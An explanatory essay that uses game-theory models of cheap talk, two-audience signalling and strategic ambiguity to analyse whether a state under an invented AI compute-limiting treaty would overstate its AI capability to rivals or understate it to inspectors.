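# Looking strong to rivals and compliant to inspectors: which way a state's AI claims err under an arms agreement

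## Why would a state want to look strong and weak at the same time?

Arms limitation is an agreed cap or ban on a weapon or capability, usually with some way to check compliance. States have negotiated such limits for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and some researchers propose them for advanced artificial intelligence. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) treats arms control as a special case of regulation in which no outside authority can force a state to keep its word. The parties rely mostly on reciprocity, so each one's behaviour depends on what it believes about the others. A state's official statements about its own weapons therefore matter a good deal, and states have reasons to slant them. No agreement capping AI capability was in force in late 2026, so this section uses an invented one as its example.

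Suppose a state called Arland has signed a treaty with its main rival and several other countries. The treaty limits training compute, the total number of calculations used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It sets a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which an agreement requires a declaration or forbids the training run. Arland's treaty forbids any run above 10^26 FLOP. The parties are worried about dangerous models, and compute is only a proxy for danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the same proxy, on the grounds that the field doesn't yet understand AI safety well enough to support a more direct rule.

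Arland's treaty office files the declarations, the formal accounts of holdings or activities that a party must give under an agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a scheme in which a state would declare both the computing hardware it owns and the work it runs on that hardware. Inspectors would then look for large undeclared runs on known machines, and for undeclared machines. The treaty office wants them to find neither. The same government's defence ministry has a different job, which is to convince the rival's generals that Arland's models are formidable and would find vulnerabilities in the rival's networks faster than anyone could fix them.

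### Reasons to look strong

Deterrence means keeping a rival from acting by making it expect to lose more than it gains. An imaginary capability therefore deters as well as a real one for as long as the rival believes in it. Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that exaggerating its strength or its willingness to fight may help a state both discourage future challenges and win concessions in current bargaining.

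Arland can impress its rivals without breaking the treaty. A state has a latent capability when it could build a weapon quickly but hasn't. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* names three mechanisms by which such a capability can deter: proliferation, delayed attack and doubt. Roughly, the state can threaten to build the weapon if provoked, threaten to build it during a conflict and retaliate later, or benefit from a rival's worry that the weapon already exists. A large stock of chips and an experienced staff might deter Arland's rivals in similar ways, and the defence ministry could boast of both without admitting to a forbidden run.

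A government that has promised its voters technological leadership also gains prestige at home by announcing that it has delivered. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Donald Trump's insistence that "[w]e are leading China, and all others". Foreigners, including the Chinese government, hear such claims too, whether or not they are accurate.

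Companies can also make a state's AI capabilities harder to judge. A capability claim is a statement, public or private, by a state or developer about what it has or can do, and a developer may have its own reasons to inflate one. *Infinite Potential*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, describes an exercise in which participants had to judge whether technical claims about AI were true. Some claims were implicit in the timelines of a Chinese crash programme, and others came from a US company asking the government for support. Foreign governments also may not distinguish a company from its state. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw AlphaGo, a Go-playing program built by a private company, as a sign of American state power.

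### Reasons to look weak

The treaty office has the plainest motive, which is that Arland has to prove its compliance. A partner that suspects a breach has little reason to keep complying itself. Arland may also have a financial motive. If other states have imposed sanctions on it or restrict its purchases of advanced chips, a record of modest, declared training runs is a good argument for easing those measures.

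Another motive to look weak is fear of a preventive attack, one meant to stop a rival from acquiring a capability it does not yet have. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and that the leading AI powers already live under this threat. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that the threat alone could lead countries to police themselves and avoid provocative development. A government under this threat can either hold back or continue development while pretending to hold back.

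Researchers disagree about how much of this fear is warranted. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a reply from a RAND researcher, argues that the threat is not credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, intelligence on AI progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious point at which to strike. Rendall and colleagues share some of these doubts, but they think a state might still risk an attack if a rival's systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. The case against the threat rests partly on both leading powers having nuclear weapons, so Arland has more to fear if it has none.

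A state also has a military reason to look weak, even without a treaty. Some capabilities work only while they are secret. *Conceal or Reveal?* describes the dilemma that an adversary that learns of such a capability may take steps to blunt it, while one that never learns of it won't be impressed by it. For example, if Arland shows off a private list of flaws in its rival's software, the rival will repair them.

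*Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2010) shows how wanting to look strong can conflict with wanting to look weak in a single crisis. In the autumn of 1950, China wanted to stop American-led forces from taking over North Korea. It moved more than 300,000 troops into the country so secretly that in late November the American command still estimated there were no more than about 70,000. The secrecy gave China surprise on the battlefield, but it also meant that nobody took China's warnings seriously.

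Slantchev's model shows why this can be rational. One state makes a demand. If the opponent refuses, war follows, but the opponent first decides whether to pay for extra forces. Suppose those forces cost 0.10 of the value of the prize, and that they cut a strong state's chance of winning by 0.25 but a weak state's by only 0.05. If the opponent believes it faces a strong state with probability *q*, it will arm when 0.25*q* + 0.05(1 − *q*) is greater than 0.10, or when *q* is above one quarter. A strong state that may have to fight wants to keep *q* below that level, and in equilibrium it sometimes does so by making the smaller demand that a weak state would make. It accepts a worse deal in return for a better chance of winning if war comes.

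A single audience can give a state reason to look both strong and weak, and the state can also switch between the two over time. An article in War on the Rocks describes how China's military long concealed its new arms but has since disclosed selected advanced weapons for effect. An arms agreement adds a second audience, the inspector, whom the state must answer while its rival is still listening.

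### Fear of attack can push either way

Fear can lead a state to overstate its AI capability as well as understate it, because a rival may attack Arland for looking weak now or for looking as though it will soon be strong. Arland's leaders should exaggerate if they expect the rival to seize whatever it can without much resistance, and play their AI programme down if they expect a strike on it before it is finished. The most dangerous position may be the middle one, where the programme is advanced enough to alarm the rival but not to deter it. A state there could gain by seeming either further behind or further ahead than it is.

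In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Burdette and colleagues at RAND judge a preventive attack unlikely overall, but find that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most cognitive work) than to prevent one. If they are right, the state about to catch up with the leader has the most reason to look weak.

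A state that wants to look weak also has to be believed. In the model in *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014), peace holds when a rival can see an arms investment perfectly, because the threat of preventive war deters the investment. When the investment can be hidden, the rival may strike without conclusive evidence that there is one. Arland could answer this by opening everything to inspection, but that could give away security secrets. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) takes up an argument by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman that arms control so often fails because the access that proves compliance also exposes such secrets. For AI, they would include model weights and algorithms, which a full account of computing work could reveal. Katzke and Futerman think fairly minor measures would help, such as keeping the largest training clusters apart from the computers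 that run military AI. Still, a state may submit an incomplete declaration to protect a secret, even if it has not breached the agreement.

### Measuring the direction of error

The direction of error tells whether a claim lies above the truth (overstatement) or below it (understatement). To find it, subtract the truth from the claim. Suppose Arland makes three statements in one week:

| Statement | Claim | Truth | Claim minus truth |
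|---|---|---|---|
| Defence ministry: test networks, out of 100, that our model can break into | 60 | 40 | +20 |
| Treaty office: our largest training run, in units of 10^26 FLOP | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| Treaty office: data centres able to host such a run | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The ministry has overstated its figure by half. The treaty office has understated its figure by a third, and the missing 0.4 × 10^26 FLOP makes a run that is above the legal limit appear to be below it. The data-centre count is accurate. An average of the three figures would be meaningless because they measure different things.

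The middle column is the weak point of the method. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are often badly wrong. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly argues that inspectors of conventional and nuclear arms rely on physical measurements that independent experts can validate, while AI has no equivalent for detecting harmful behaviour in advance. Often the best available estimate of the truth will be a range. If independent testers put Arland's model at 35 to 45 networks, a claim of 60 is too high by at least 15, and a claim of 43 gets no score because it falls within the range.

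Some statements have a measurable error but carry no information. Cheap talk is a statement that a speaker can make without giving anything up, that binds no one and that the listener can't check. Fearon argues that if a rival demanded less of states that announced they would fight hard, every state would announce it, so the rival learns nothing from the announcement. Similarly, if Arland's ministry would say "60" whether the true figure were 20, 40 or 60, a rival learns nothing from the number, even when it is correct. Strategic ambiguity, which means deliberately leaving others unsure whether one has a capability, needs separate treatment because a government that neither confirms nor denies a capability has made no claim to compare with the truth.

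### Capability, intention and compliance

Suppose Arland's foreign minister says, "We could train a model above the limit within a month, but we have never tried and never will." The sentence makes three claims, about capability, compliance and intention. The first may be true, the second false and the third unknown. Rating the whole sentence "partly true" would not tell an inspector which claim is false, so each claim needs its own score. For intentions and breaches, "too low" means the government admits to less than it plans or has done.

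Patell and Guest draw a similar distinction from the rival's point of view. A government frightened of American AI may doubt that a decisive advantage is technically possible, that the United States is close to one, or that it would use one to threaten other countries' survival. The more the government doubts that such an advantage is possible or near, the less reassurance it needs about how the United States would use it. A rival certain that the United States alone will gain such power is hard to reassure. A state could in principle truthfully say both that it is powerful and that it means no harm, but a rival can check the claim about intentions far less easily than the claim about power.

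A state can also be both strong and compliant, because the treaty limits FLOP, which is only a proxy for capability. If Arland's engineers get an excellent model out of 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP, the defence ministry can call it formidable and the treaty office can call it legal, and both are right. The double incentive leads to false statements only when the model is too weak to impress rivals or used too much compute to satisfy inspectors.

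### Three candidate answers

Which way, then, should an outsider expect official claims to miss?

- **Upward.** Deterrence, leverage and prestige outweigh the rest, and states regularly claim more than they have. Hidden programmes that turn out larger than declared would count against this.
- **Downward.** Fear of attack and punishment outweighs the rest, and states regularly admit to less than they have. Empty boasts would count against it.
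- **It depends** on the audience and on what the state is claiming. Almost any record fits some version of this answer, so anyone who holds it should name the directions beforehand. A reasonable version predicts capability claims to rivals that are too high, and both declarations to inspectors and statements of intention that are too low.

The evidence has to come mostly from nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) defends the comparison because in both fields an agreement would have to restrain companies as well as governments, protect sensitive information, and verify nationwide inventories of items that also have civilian uses, all against well-resourced adversaries. It also notes that states were then less willing to accept burdensome verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they gave AI security a fairly low priority, though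 the gap might narrow as the risks became more pressing. An AI inspector with weaker powers than a nuclear inspector would catch fewer understatements, so a state would have less reason to avoid making them.

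## Can a rival and an inspector both believe the same statement?

Both can believe a public statement, sometimes even from a government that would have lied to each of them in private. Because Arland wants to look strong to its rival and weak to the inspector, a lie that helps with one audience hurts with the other. If the harm outweighs the help, Arland does best to tell the truth. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, worked out the exact conditions. Their model also gives a first idea of which way claims will err when those conditions fail.

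### The model

A sender knows which of two situations (economists call them "states of the world") is true. Two listeners don't know, though everyone agrees on the probability π of situation 1. The sender says something, and each listener then chooses between an action that suits situation 1 and one that suits situation 2. Each listener wants to pick the action that fits the true situation, and neither listener's payoff depends on what the other does.

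The sender's payoff is the sum of two parts, one for each listener. If the first listener picks the action that fits the situation, the sender gets *v*₁ in situation 1 and *v*₂ in situation 2. If the second listener does, the sender gets *w*₁ or *w*₂. A wrong action adds zero, so if one of these four values is negative, the sender would rather have that listener choose wrongly in that situation.

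The sender's statements are cheap talk, so a listener can judge them only by asking whether the sender would have a reason to lie. Suppose the sender speaks privately to the first listener, which believes whatever it hears. Telling the truth brings the sender *v*₁ in situation 1 and *v*₂ in situation 2, while lying always brings zero. The sender is honest in both situations only if *v*₁ and *v*₂ are both at least zero. Honesty in only one situation isn't enough, because the listener would then hear the same words in both and learn nothing. By the same reasoning, the sender is honest with the second listener in private only if *w*₁ and *w*₂ are both at least zero.

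In public, one statement reaches both listeners, so a lie misleads both and brings the sender zero in total. The truth brings *v*₁ + *w*₁ in situation 1 and *v*₂ + *w*₂ in situation 2, so public honesty requires only that each sum be at least zero. A sender who would be honest with each listener alone always meets this condition, because none of the four payoffs is negative. A sender who would be honest with neither listener alone can also meet it, because a gain from one listener can offset a loss from the other.

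Even when honesty is possible, it isn't guaranteed, because there is always another equilibrium in which the sender's words carry no information and the listeners ignore them and act on what they already believed.

### Arland speaks in public

This example uses made-up payoffs for Arland, not Farrell and Gibbons's own. In situation 1 Arland is strong and over the treaty limit, and in situation 2 it is weak and within the limit. The rival does best to hold back if Arland is strong and to press its demands if Arland is weak. The inspector does best to act against Arland if it is over the limit and to do nothing otherwise.

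| Situation | If the rival gets it right | If the inspector gets it right | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: strong, over the limit | *v*₁ = 4 | *w*₁ = −3 | 1 |
| 2: weak, within the limit | *v*₂ = −2 | *w*₂ = 5 | 3 |

A strong Arland gains 4 when the rival holds back and loses 3 when the inspector acts. A weak Arland loses 2 when the rival sees its weakness and presses, and gains 5 when the inspector leaves it alone rather than wrongly accusing it. Because a wrong action counts as zero in each situation, we can use these numbers to compare a lie with the truth within one situation, but not to tell whether Arland would rather be strong or weak.

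When Arland speaks to each listener in private, neither can believe it. A weak Arland would tell the rival it was strong, because that raises its payoff from −2 to 0, and a strong Arland would tell the inspector it was weak, because that raises its payoff from −3 to 0.

When Arland makes its claim in public, a strong Arland that admits its strength gets 4 − 3 = 1. If it claims to be weak, the rival presses and the inspector does nothing, so Arland gets 0. A weak Arland that admits its weakness gets −2 + 5 = 3. If it claims to be strong, the rival holds back, but the inspector acts against a country that has done nothing wrong, and Arland gets 0. Arland therefore does better by telling the truth in either case, and both listeners can work this out.

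Farrell and Gibbons use the term "mutual discipline" for cases where two audiences may be able to believe what a speaker tells them together, even though neither should believe what it is told alone. One of their examples is a firm that wants bond raters to think it rich and its union to think it poor.

### The five possible cases

Mutual discipline is one of five cases, which differ in whether honest talk is possible in private and in public. The table gives illustrative payoffs for each case, with the payoff for situation 1 first.

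| Case | Honest in private? | Honest in public? | First listener | Second listener | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | With both | Yes | 4, 3 | 2, 5 | 6, 8 |
| One-sided discipline | With one | Yes | 4, 3 | −3, 5 | 1, 8 |
| Mutual discipline | With neither | Yes | 4, −2 | −3, 5 | 1, 3 |
| Subversion | With one | No | 4, 3 | −6, 5 | −2, 8 |
| No communication | With neither | No | 4, −2 | −6, 5 | −2, 3 |

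Subversion is the case in which adding a second audience stops a speaker from being honest with the first. Suppose the first listener is an ally deciding what kind of help to send. Arland wants its ally to know the truth in either situation, so it would be honest in private. With the inspector listening too, a strong Arland that told the truth would gain 4 from the ally and lose 6 to the inspector. It would rather mislead both, so the ally can no longer trust what Arland says.

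Farrell and Gibbons suggest that if every statement in treaty negotiations and summits were public, leaders might play to the public so much that only posturing would be left. So their model doesn't support a general rule that public statements are more credible than private ones. Publicity helps when the sender's temptations to deceive the two audiences offset each other, but it harms an honest relationship with one audience when the temptation to deceive the other is large enough.

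In both one-sided discipline and subversion, the sender would be honest in private with one listener and dishonest with the other. The two cases differ only in which incentive is stronger, and that determines whether the sender is honest in public. With the numbers above, the outcome changes when the inspector's penalty exceeds 4.

### Which lie Arland tells

In the example with the rival and the inspector, doubling the inspector's penalty changes *w*₁ from −3 to −6. A strong Arland would then get 4 − 6 = −2 from telling the truth, so it prefers to say "weak" and get 0. A weak Arland also says "weak", which is true, so any error understates Arland's strength.

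Suppose the penalty returns to its original value but visible weakness is more dangerous, so that *v*₂ is −7 instead of −2. A weak Arland then gets −7 + 5 = −2 from honesty, and it prefers to say "strong". A strong Arland also says "strong", which is true, so any error overstates Arland's strength.

A strong country understates its AI capabilities when it would lose more to the inspector than it gains by deterring its rival, and a weak country overstates them when it would lose more to its rival than it gains by satisfying the inspector. If both happen at once, each kind of country wants to pass for the other, and claims can be too high or too low. To predict which way claims will err, an outsider has to estimate the stakes with both audiences, since knowing only that Arland fears its rival, or that it fears sanctions, isn't enough.

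If listeners know that Arland would say "weak" in either situation, they ignore it, and Arland then has no reason to say "weak" rather than anything else. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, points out that pure cheap talk doesn't determine which words speakers use, which makes it hard to explain why claims are so often inflated. The predictions above therefore need a further assumption, and the simplest is a small chance that both listeners are credulous. What Arland says then matters only when they are, so it does better by saying "weak" in both situations when *w*₁ is −6, and by saying "strong" when *v*₂ is −7 instead.

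Kartik's own solution is to attach a penalty to lying, such as the risk that an audit catches the liar. His model has one listener and one sender, who wants to seem stronger than it is. In the equilibria he describes, almost every sender exaggerates, and the listener expects this and marks the claim down, so a sender who told the truth would look weaker than it was. Claims come close to the truth when the penalty is very large. As it nears zero, they become extremely inflated, and many different senders make the same claim. By the same logic, a country that wants an inspector to think its programme is small would declare too little, and the inspector would mark the figure up. Claims can therefore be consistently wrong in one direction without misleading their audience on average.

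### When silence beats honesty

Mutual discipline makes honesty possible, but Arland may still not want to be honest. Farrell and Gibbons illustrate the problem with a boss who has two candidates for one promotion. If she tells both the truth, the one with poor prospects leaves, whereas both stay if she says nothing and each thinks her own chances are good enough.

Suppose the rival holds back and the inspector does nothing when Arland stays silent. A strong Arland then gets 4 from the rival's caution and loses nothing to the inspector, compared with the 1 it would get by being honest. A weak Arland gets 5 from the inspector and loses nothing to the rival, compared with 3 for honesty. Because Arland prefers silence in both situations, its silence doesn't reveal whether it is strong or weak. This is an instance of Farrell and Gibbons's Proposition 3, under which a sender in the mutual-discipline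 case may prefer to reveal nothing, even after learning which situation it is in.

Whether the listeners react this way depends on which mistakes they most want to avoid. Suppose holding back against a strong Arland is worth 3 to the rival, and pressing a weak one is worth 1. The rival then holds back when 3π is greater than 1 − π, which means π is above one quarter. The inspector may worry more about a false accusation. If leaving a compliant Arland alone is worth 3 and catching a violator is worth 1, the inspector acts only when π is above three quarters. When π is between one quarter and three quarters, Arland gets both outcomes it wants, because the rival holds back and the inspector does not act.

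| Probability that Arland is strong | Rival hears nothing and... | Inspector hears nothing and... | Strong Arland: silent / honest | Weak Arland: silent / honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | presses | does nothing | 0 / 1 | 3 / 3 |
| 0.5 | holds back | does nothing | 4 / 1 | 5 / 3 |
| 0.9 | holds back | acts | 1 / 1 | 0 / 3 |

Silence is the better choice only in the middle row, where outsiders are quite unsure. In the other two rows, honesty is at least as good as silence in both situations and better in one.

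Farrell and Gibbons also think that honest talk should occur in those other rows. When the probability is 0.1, a strong Arland can say that it is strong and that it would only lose by saying so if it weren't. The listeners can see that this reasoning is sound, so they should believe it. When the probability is 0.5, no version of Arland wants to make this argument. Farrell and Gibbons expect such a sender to refuse to speak in public, though it may be happy to make meaningless statements in private.

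This makes strategic ambiguity rational, at least when listeners respond to silence in ways that suit Arland. A rival that can attack, or an inspector that can demand access, may respond very differently. If silence would lead the rival to press and the inspector to act, a strong Arland would lose 3 by staying silent and a weak one would lose 2, and Arland would do better to speak.

### Confidential declarations

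The discipline depends on the rival and the inspector hearing the same statement. Suppose Arland's treaty keeps declarations confidential from the rival to protect military secrets. The defence ministry then talks to the rival, the treaty office talks to the inspector, and the sums in the right-hand column of Arland's first table no longer matter. Each relationship has to pass the private test by itself, and neither does, so Arland tells the rival "strong" and the inspector "weak" whatever the truth is.

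A public statement prevents this because the sender commits itself not to tell each listener a different lie, as Goltsman and Pavlov (2011) put it in *How to talk to multiple audiences*. In Arland's treaty, the rival is also a party. If all parties receive the declarations, they are public for this purpose, even if they are never published.

Confidentiality doesn't always help Arland. If the rival thinks Arland is probably weak, a strong Arland with only private channels can't convince it otherwise, and gets 0 instead of the 1 it would have got from a public statement. But in the middle range, where silence benefits Arland, private channels work just as well and look more cooperative. A government might defend confidentiality as a way to protect secrets when it mainly wants to avoid making the same statement to everyone. Treaty designers have to weigh that possibility against the need to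 protect real secrets.

Goltsman and Pavlov extend the analysis to a quantity that can take any value from 0 to 1, which is closer to a declaration of training compute. Each listener picks a number, and the number it prefers may differ from the sender's by some bias. In their simplest version, every value is equally likely and losses grow with the square of the distance from the preferred number. A sender speaking privately to a listener can then tell it nothing useful if the bias is at least 1/4. A sender who speaks publicly and cares equally about both listeners behaves as if it faced one listener whose bias is the average of theirs.

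With biases of −1/2 and +1/2, the sender can tell neither listener anything in private but can tell both the exact truth in public, because it wants to overstate the number to one and understate it to the other, and the two distortions cancel. With biases of 0 and +1/2, the sender can be completely open with the first listener in private, but public talk conveys nothing because the average bias is 1/4. When the average bias is between 0 and 1/4, the sender can make a public statement that is true but vague. With biases of 0 and +1/4, for example, the most informative public statement reveals only whether the number is above or below 0.75.

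If this carries over to arms agreements, Arland could credibly give the public an exact compute figure only if the two pressures on it happened to balance. Otherwise listeners could rely on at most a broad range. They would have no good reason to trust the extra precision of an exact figure, even if it sounded more candid.

Mixing public and private statements can convey more than either does alone when the quantity lies on a scale. In Farrell and Gibbons's simpler model, though, Goltsman and Pavlov found no mixture that conveyed more than both purely public and purely private statements.

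### The model in the laboratory

*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov, 2010) tested these predictions on 48 Princeton students, in four sessions of 12. In each round, a computer tossed a fair coin and showed the result to a sender, who told a listener "Heads" or "Tails", truthfully or not. The listener, who had not seen the coin, then chose between two actions. Students played 18 rounds in pairs, then 20 in groups of three, where two listeners received the same message. The computer reshuffled groups and roles every round, and each student earned between $24.80 and $33.20.

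Each public game combined two private games, which made it possible to measure the effect of adding a second listener. In the mutual-discipline game, the sender faced the same kind of conflict that Arland faces. The sender wanted one listener to act as if the coin had landed heads and the other as if it had landed tails, whatever the coin showed. If both listeners believed the message, the sender earned 30 points for telling the truth and 20 for lying.

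| Game | Truthful messages in private | Truthful messages in public | Prediction for public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual discipline | 43% and 63% | 94% | 100% |
| One-sided discipline | 96% and 72% | 92% | 100% |
| Subversion | 97% and 72% | 80% | 50% |

(The two private figures are for the two listeners separately. A rate of 50% means that the message carries no information.)

Mutual discipline had a large effect. Subversion was weaker than predicted, since senders still told the truth in four rounds out of five. Battaglini and Makarov compared the public game in each of the five cases with its two private counterparts. The senders' behaviour changed as predicted in all ten comparisons, and the listeners' in eight.

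The listeners' mistakes matter for Arland because an honest claim is of little use if nobody believes it. In the one-sided discipline game, the listener whose interests conflicted with the sender's followed the message in only 17% of rounds, although 92% of messages were true. Battaglini and Makarov suspect that this listener looked only at its own conflict with the sender and forgot that the other listener was keeping the sender honest. That can't be the whole explanation, because listeners with the same conflict followed the message 56% of the time in private. In the subversion game, the listener who could have trusted the sender in private followed the public message in 22% of rounds, even though most messages were true. These listeners would have earned more by believing what they heard.

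Listeners made fewer of these mistakes with practice, especially in the games they found hardest. But an inspector who considers only Arland's reasons to deceive inspectors could make the same error and dismiss a statement that the rival's presence had made reliable.

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Drugov, Hernán-González and colleagues, 2013) reports a second experiment in which public talk also disciplined senders, but much less than the theory predicts. It seems safe to conclude that the effect exists, but not to rely on its size. Battaglini and Makarov's senders also had to choose "Heads" or "Tails", so their experiment didn't test whether people would rather keep quiet. In the mutual-discipline game, a sender would have earned 40 points if both listeners had guessed the way the sender wanted, more than the 30 for the truth.

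### Where the model stops

With only two situations, a strong Arland is always over the limit, so it can't publicly claim strength without also admitting a violation to the inspector. This keeps its public claims honest. If Arland can also be strong and compliant, as is possible under a limit on compute, the claim "we are strong and within the limit" satisfies both audiences. A strong Arland that has broken the limit would rather say this than confess, because the rival still holds back and the inspector no longer acts. It gets 4 instead of 1, so Arland is no longer fully honest, even in public. Where a government can credibly claim to be strong without admitting a violation, the inspector needs evidence besides the government's word.

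Extra situations can weaken public talk in other ways. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, considers a sender who could be in any of three situations and finds cases in which the sender can inform the listeners privately but no public statement is credible. This cannot happen in Farrell and Gibbons's two-situation model. They note that with three situations a sender may reveal one and blur the other two, so that public talk falls between discipline and subversion. They also considered only senders who follow a fixed rule. Goltsman and Pavlov show that, even with two situations, senders who sometimes randomise can convey a little information in cases where Farrell and Gibbons found none.

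The model also leaves out checking, which is an inspector's main job. Koessler (2008), in *Lobbying with two audiences*, lets the sender make statements that it can certify as true. Mutual discipline then disappears, and the reverse can occur, where the sender reveals the truth to both listeners in private but not in public.

Better ways to verify AI claims might make confidential declarations more informative and public ones less so. Suppose Arland can prove the truth but can't fake a proof. In private, a strong Arland would prove its strength to the rival, who would take a lack of proof as weakness. A weak Arland would likewise prove its compliance to the inspector. Each listener would learn the truth without needing the other. But suppose the declaration is public and the stakes are high on both sides, with *w*₁ at −6 and *v*₂ at −7. Proving the truth would leave Arland with −2 whether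 it is strong or weak, while silence would bring 4 or 5 if the listeners gave it the benefit of the doubt, so it would keep its proof to itself.

Some declarations aren't cheap talk even without an inspection, because the declared number itself has legal consequences. Farrell and Gibbons describe a similar case in accounting. During the inflation of the 1970s, many American firms kept an accounting method that made their profits look higher, although it also raised their taxes. One explanation is that they wanted to impress the stock market. Their tax bills depended on the profits they reported, whatever the tax authority believed. A government that declares a training run above the limit is in the same position if the treaty penalises the declaration automatically.

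Farrell and Gibbons leave out reputation, and the sender in their model speaks only once. Arland would file declarations year after year, and a lie discovered later could discredit both its boasts and its denials. That risk should make Arland more careful, although a government that has already lied may keep lying to stay consistent.

The last simplification is that neither listener cares what the other does. In reality, a rival may hold back until the inspector reports, or attack because sanctions have already weakened Arland. *Going Public* (Du, Li and Xu, 2026) studies listeners whose decisions interact because a project goes ahead only if enough of them accept it. It finds that public messages can then achieve anything that private ones can, which isn't true in Farrell and Gibbons's model. The result doesn't transfer directly, since an arms agreement isn't a vote, but it means that the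 case for confidential talks depends partly on how closely the rival's decision is tied to the inspector's.

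## Does it pay to leave a rival in doubt, and did Iraq do so?

Leaving a rival in doubt can help a country. A rival that isn't sure whether the country is armed may hold back, and creating that doubt costs less than building a weapon. The evidence that Saddam Hussein created doubt on purpose is weak, though his Iraq is the usual example.

Farrell and Gibbons took a country's strength as given and asked what the country could credibly say. But governments also choose whether to arm, and that choice depends on who will find out. Baliga and Sjöström (2008) modeled this choice in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, which opens with the example of Saddam.

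### Arming, hiding and attacking

In the model, a big power has advanced weapons and a small power starts without them. The small power can pay for a weapons programme, which may fail, and the big power sees neither the spending nor the result. The small power then either admits inspectors or creates strategic ambiguity by turning them away, and the big power decides whether to attack.

Only the big power's leader knows how attractive they find an attack. The leader may be a dove, who normally leaves the small power alone, a hawk, who attacks whether or not it is armed, or an opportunist, who attacks only if it is unarmed. Likewise, only the small power's leader knows why they want weapons. Most are normal and want them for defence, but a few are what Baliga and Sjöström call "crazy", meaning they might, for example, share the weapons with terrorists. Inspectors can find weapons but can't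 tell which kind of leader owns them.

The numbers in this example are invented. The small power loses 12 if it is attacked. If it is armed, it can fight back, which cuts its loss to 2 and makes the big power lose 10. A weapons programme lowers the small power's payoff by 2.5 and works half the time. One small-power leader in ten is crazy. The big power loses 4 if a normal leader is left with weapons and 14 if a crazy one is, for an average of 5. Before subtracting any of these losses, the big power's leader gains between −4 and 6 from attacking, with every value in that range equally likely.

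Leaders with a negative gain are doves (40% of cases). Any leader with a positive gain will attack a country known to be unarmed. Attacking an armed country whose leader is of unknown type brings a payoff of the gain minus 10, while holding back brings −5, so only leaders with a gain above 5 attack. These leaders are hawks (10%), and the other 50% are opportunists.

### Full disclosure and full ambiguity

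In the full-disclosure equilibrium, an armed country lets inspectors in because proof of its weapons deters opportunists. An unarmed country has no reason to let them in, so its refusal reveals that it is unarmed. It then faces a 60% chance of attack, compared with 10% for an armed country. A normal leader therefore does better with a weapons programme (an expected payoff of −6.2) than without one (−7.2), ignoring the small loss from hosting inspectors. Every small power tries to arm, and half succeed.

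In the full-ambiguity equilibrium, no small power lets inspectors in, so the big power must decide whether to attack without knowing whether its rival is armed. Crazy leaders always try to arm, and normal leaders try four times out of nine, which leaves a quarter of small powers armed. This deters opportunists whose gain from attacking is below 1, while those with a higher gain attack. The chance of attack is therefore 50%, which gives a normal leader an expected payoff of −6 with or without a programme.

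| | Full disclosure | Full ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the small power is armed | 50% | 25% |
| Chance of attack if it is unarmed | 60% | 50% |
| Chance of attack if it is armed | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of attack overall | 35% | 50% |
| Payoff to a normal small-power leader | −6.2 | −6.0 |
| Payoff to a dove | −2.5 | −1.5 |
| Payoff to an opportunist with a gain of 1 | −2.0 | −1.5 |
| Payoff to a hawk with a gain of 6 | 1.0 | 3.5 |

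Doubt halves the number of weapons, because an unarmed country is a little safer than it would be if everyone knew the truth and so has less reason to arm. The big power is better off too, whatever type its leader is, because it is less likely to face weapons.

But there is more war, because opportunists with a gain between 1 and 5 now attack without knowing whether the country is armed. A quarter of the time it is, and they would have left it alone had they known. Baliga and Sjöström call these attacks mistakes, and whether the small power benefits from doubt depends on how common they are. In this example the small power comes out slightly ahead, mainly because it saves on weapons. With other numbers it could lose even while the big power gained.

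An armed country could try to prevent such a mistake by showing its weapons. It doesn't, because the big power would conclude that a leader who did so was crazy, and in this example even doves would attack a crazy leader with weapons. That conclusion is reasonable, because a crazy leader values the weapons more in peacetime and so has more to gain from scaring attackers away.

### Tough talk and conciliatory talk

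In the example, every type of big-power leader prefers doubt only if the programme costs between about 2.3 and 2.6. Above that range, normal leaders wouldn't arm even if they had no way to hide the result, so the big power gains nothing from ambiguity. Below it, so many small powers arm anyway that some opportunists would rather know what they are facing.

If the cost falls to about 1.9, a third equilibrium, with mixed inspections, is possible. In it, the big power sends a message before the small power decides whether to arm. Opportunists with a gain between about 0.8 and 3 send a tough message, which amounts to a demand for inspections. The small power then tries to arm and, if it succeeds, shows the inspectors its weapons. All other leaders send a conciliatory message, and the small power responds by refusing inspections and arming less often, so it has weapons with a 40% chance instead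 of 50%.

Hawks therefore send the same conciliatory message as doves, because they will attack in any case and want the target to be unarmed. After a conciliatory message, the small power still faces a 38% chance of attack. If hawks were much more common relative to doves, the message would reassure no one and the equilibrium would disappear.

### Which assumptions carry the result

The result depends on the crazy type. If the big power had no great fear of weapons in the wrong hands, a country could always make an attack less likely by showing its weapons. Every armed country would then do so, and full disclosure would be the only equilibrium.

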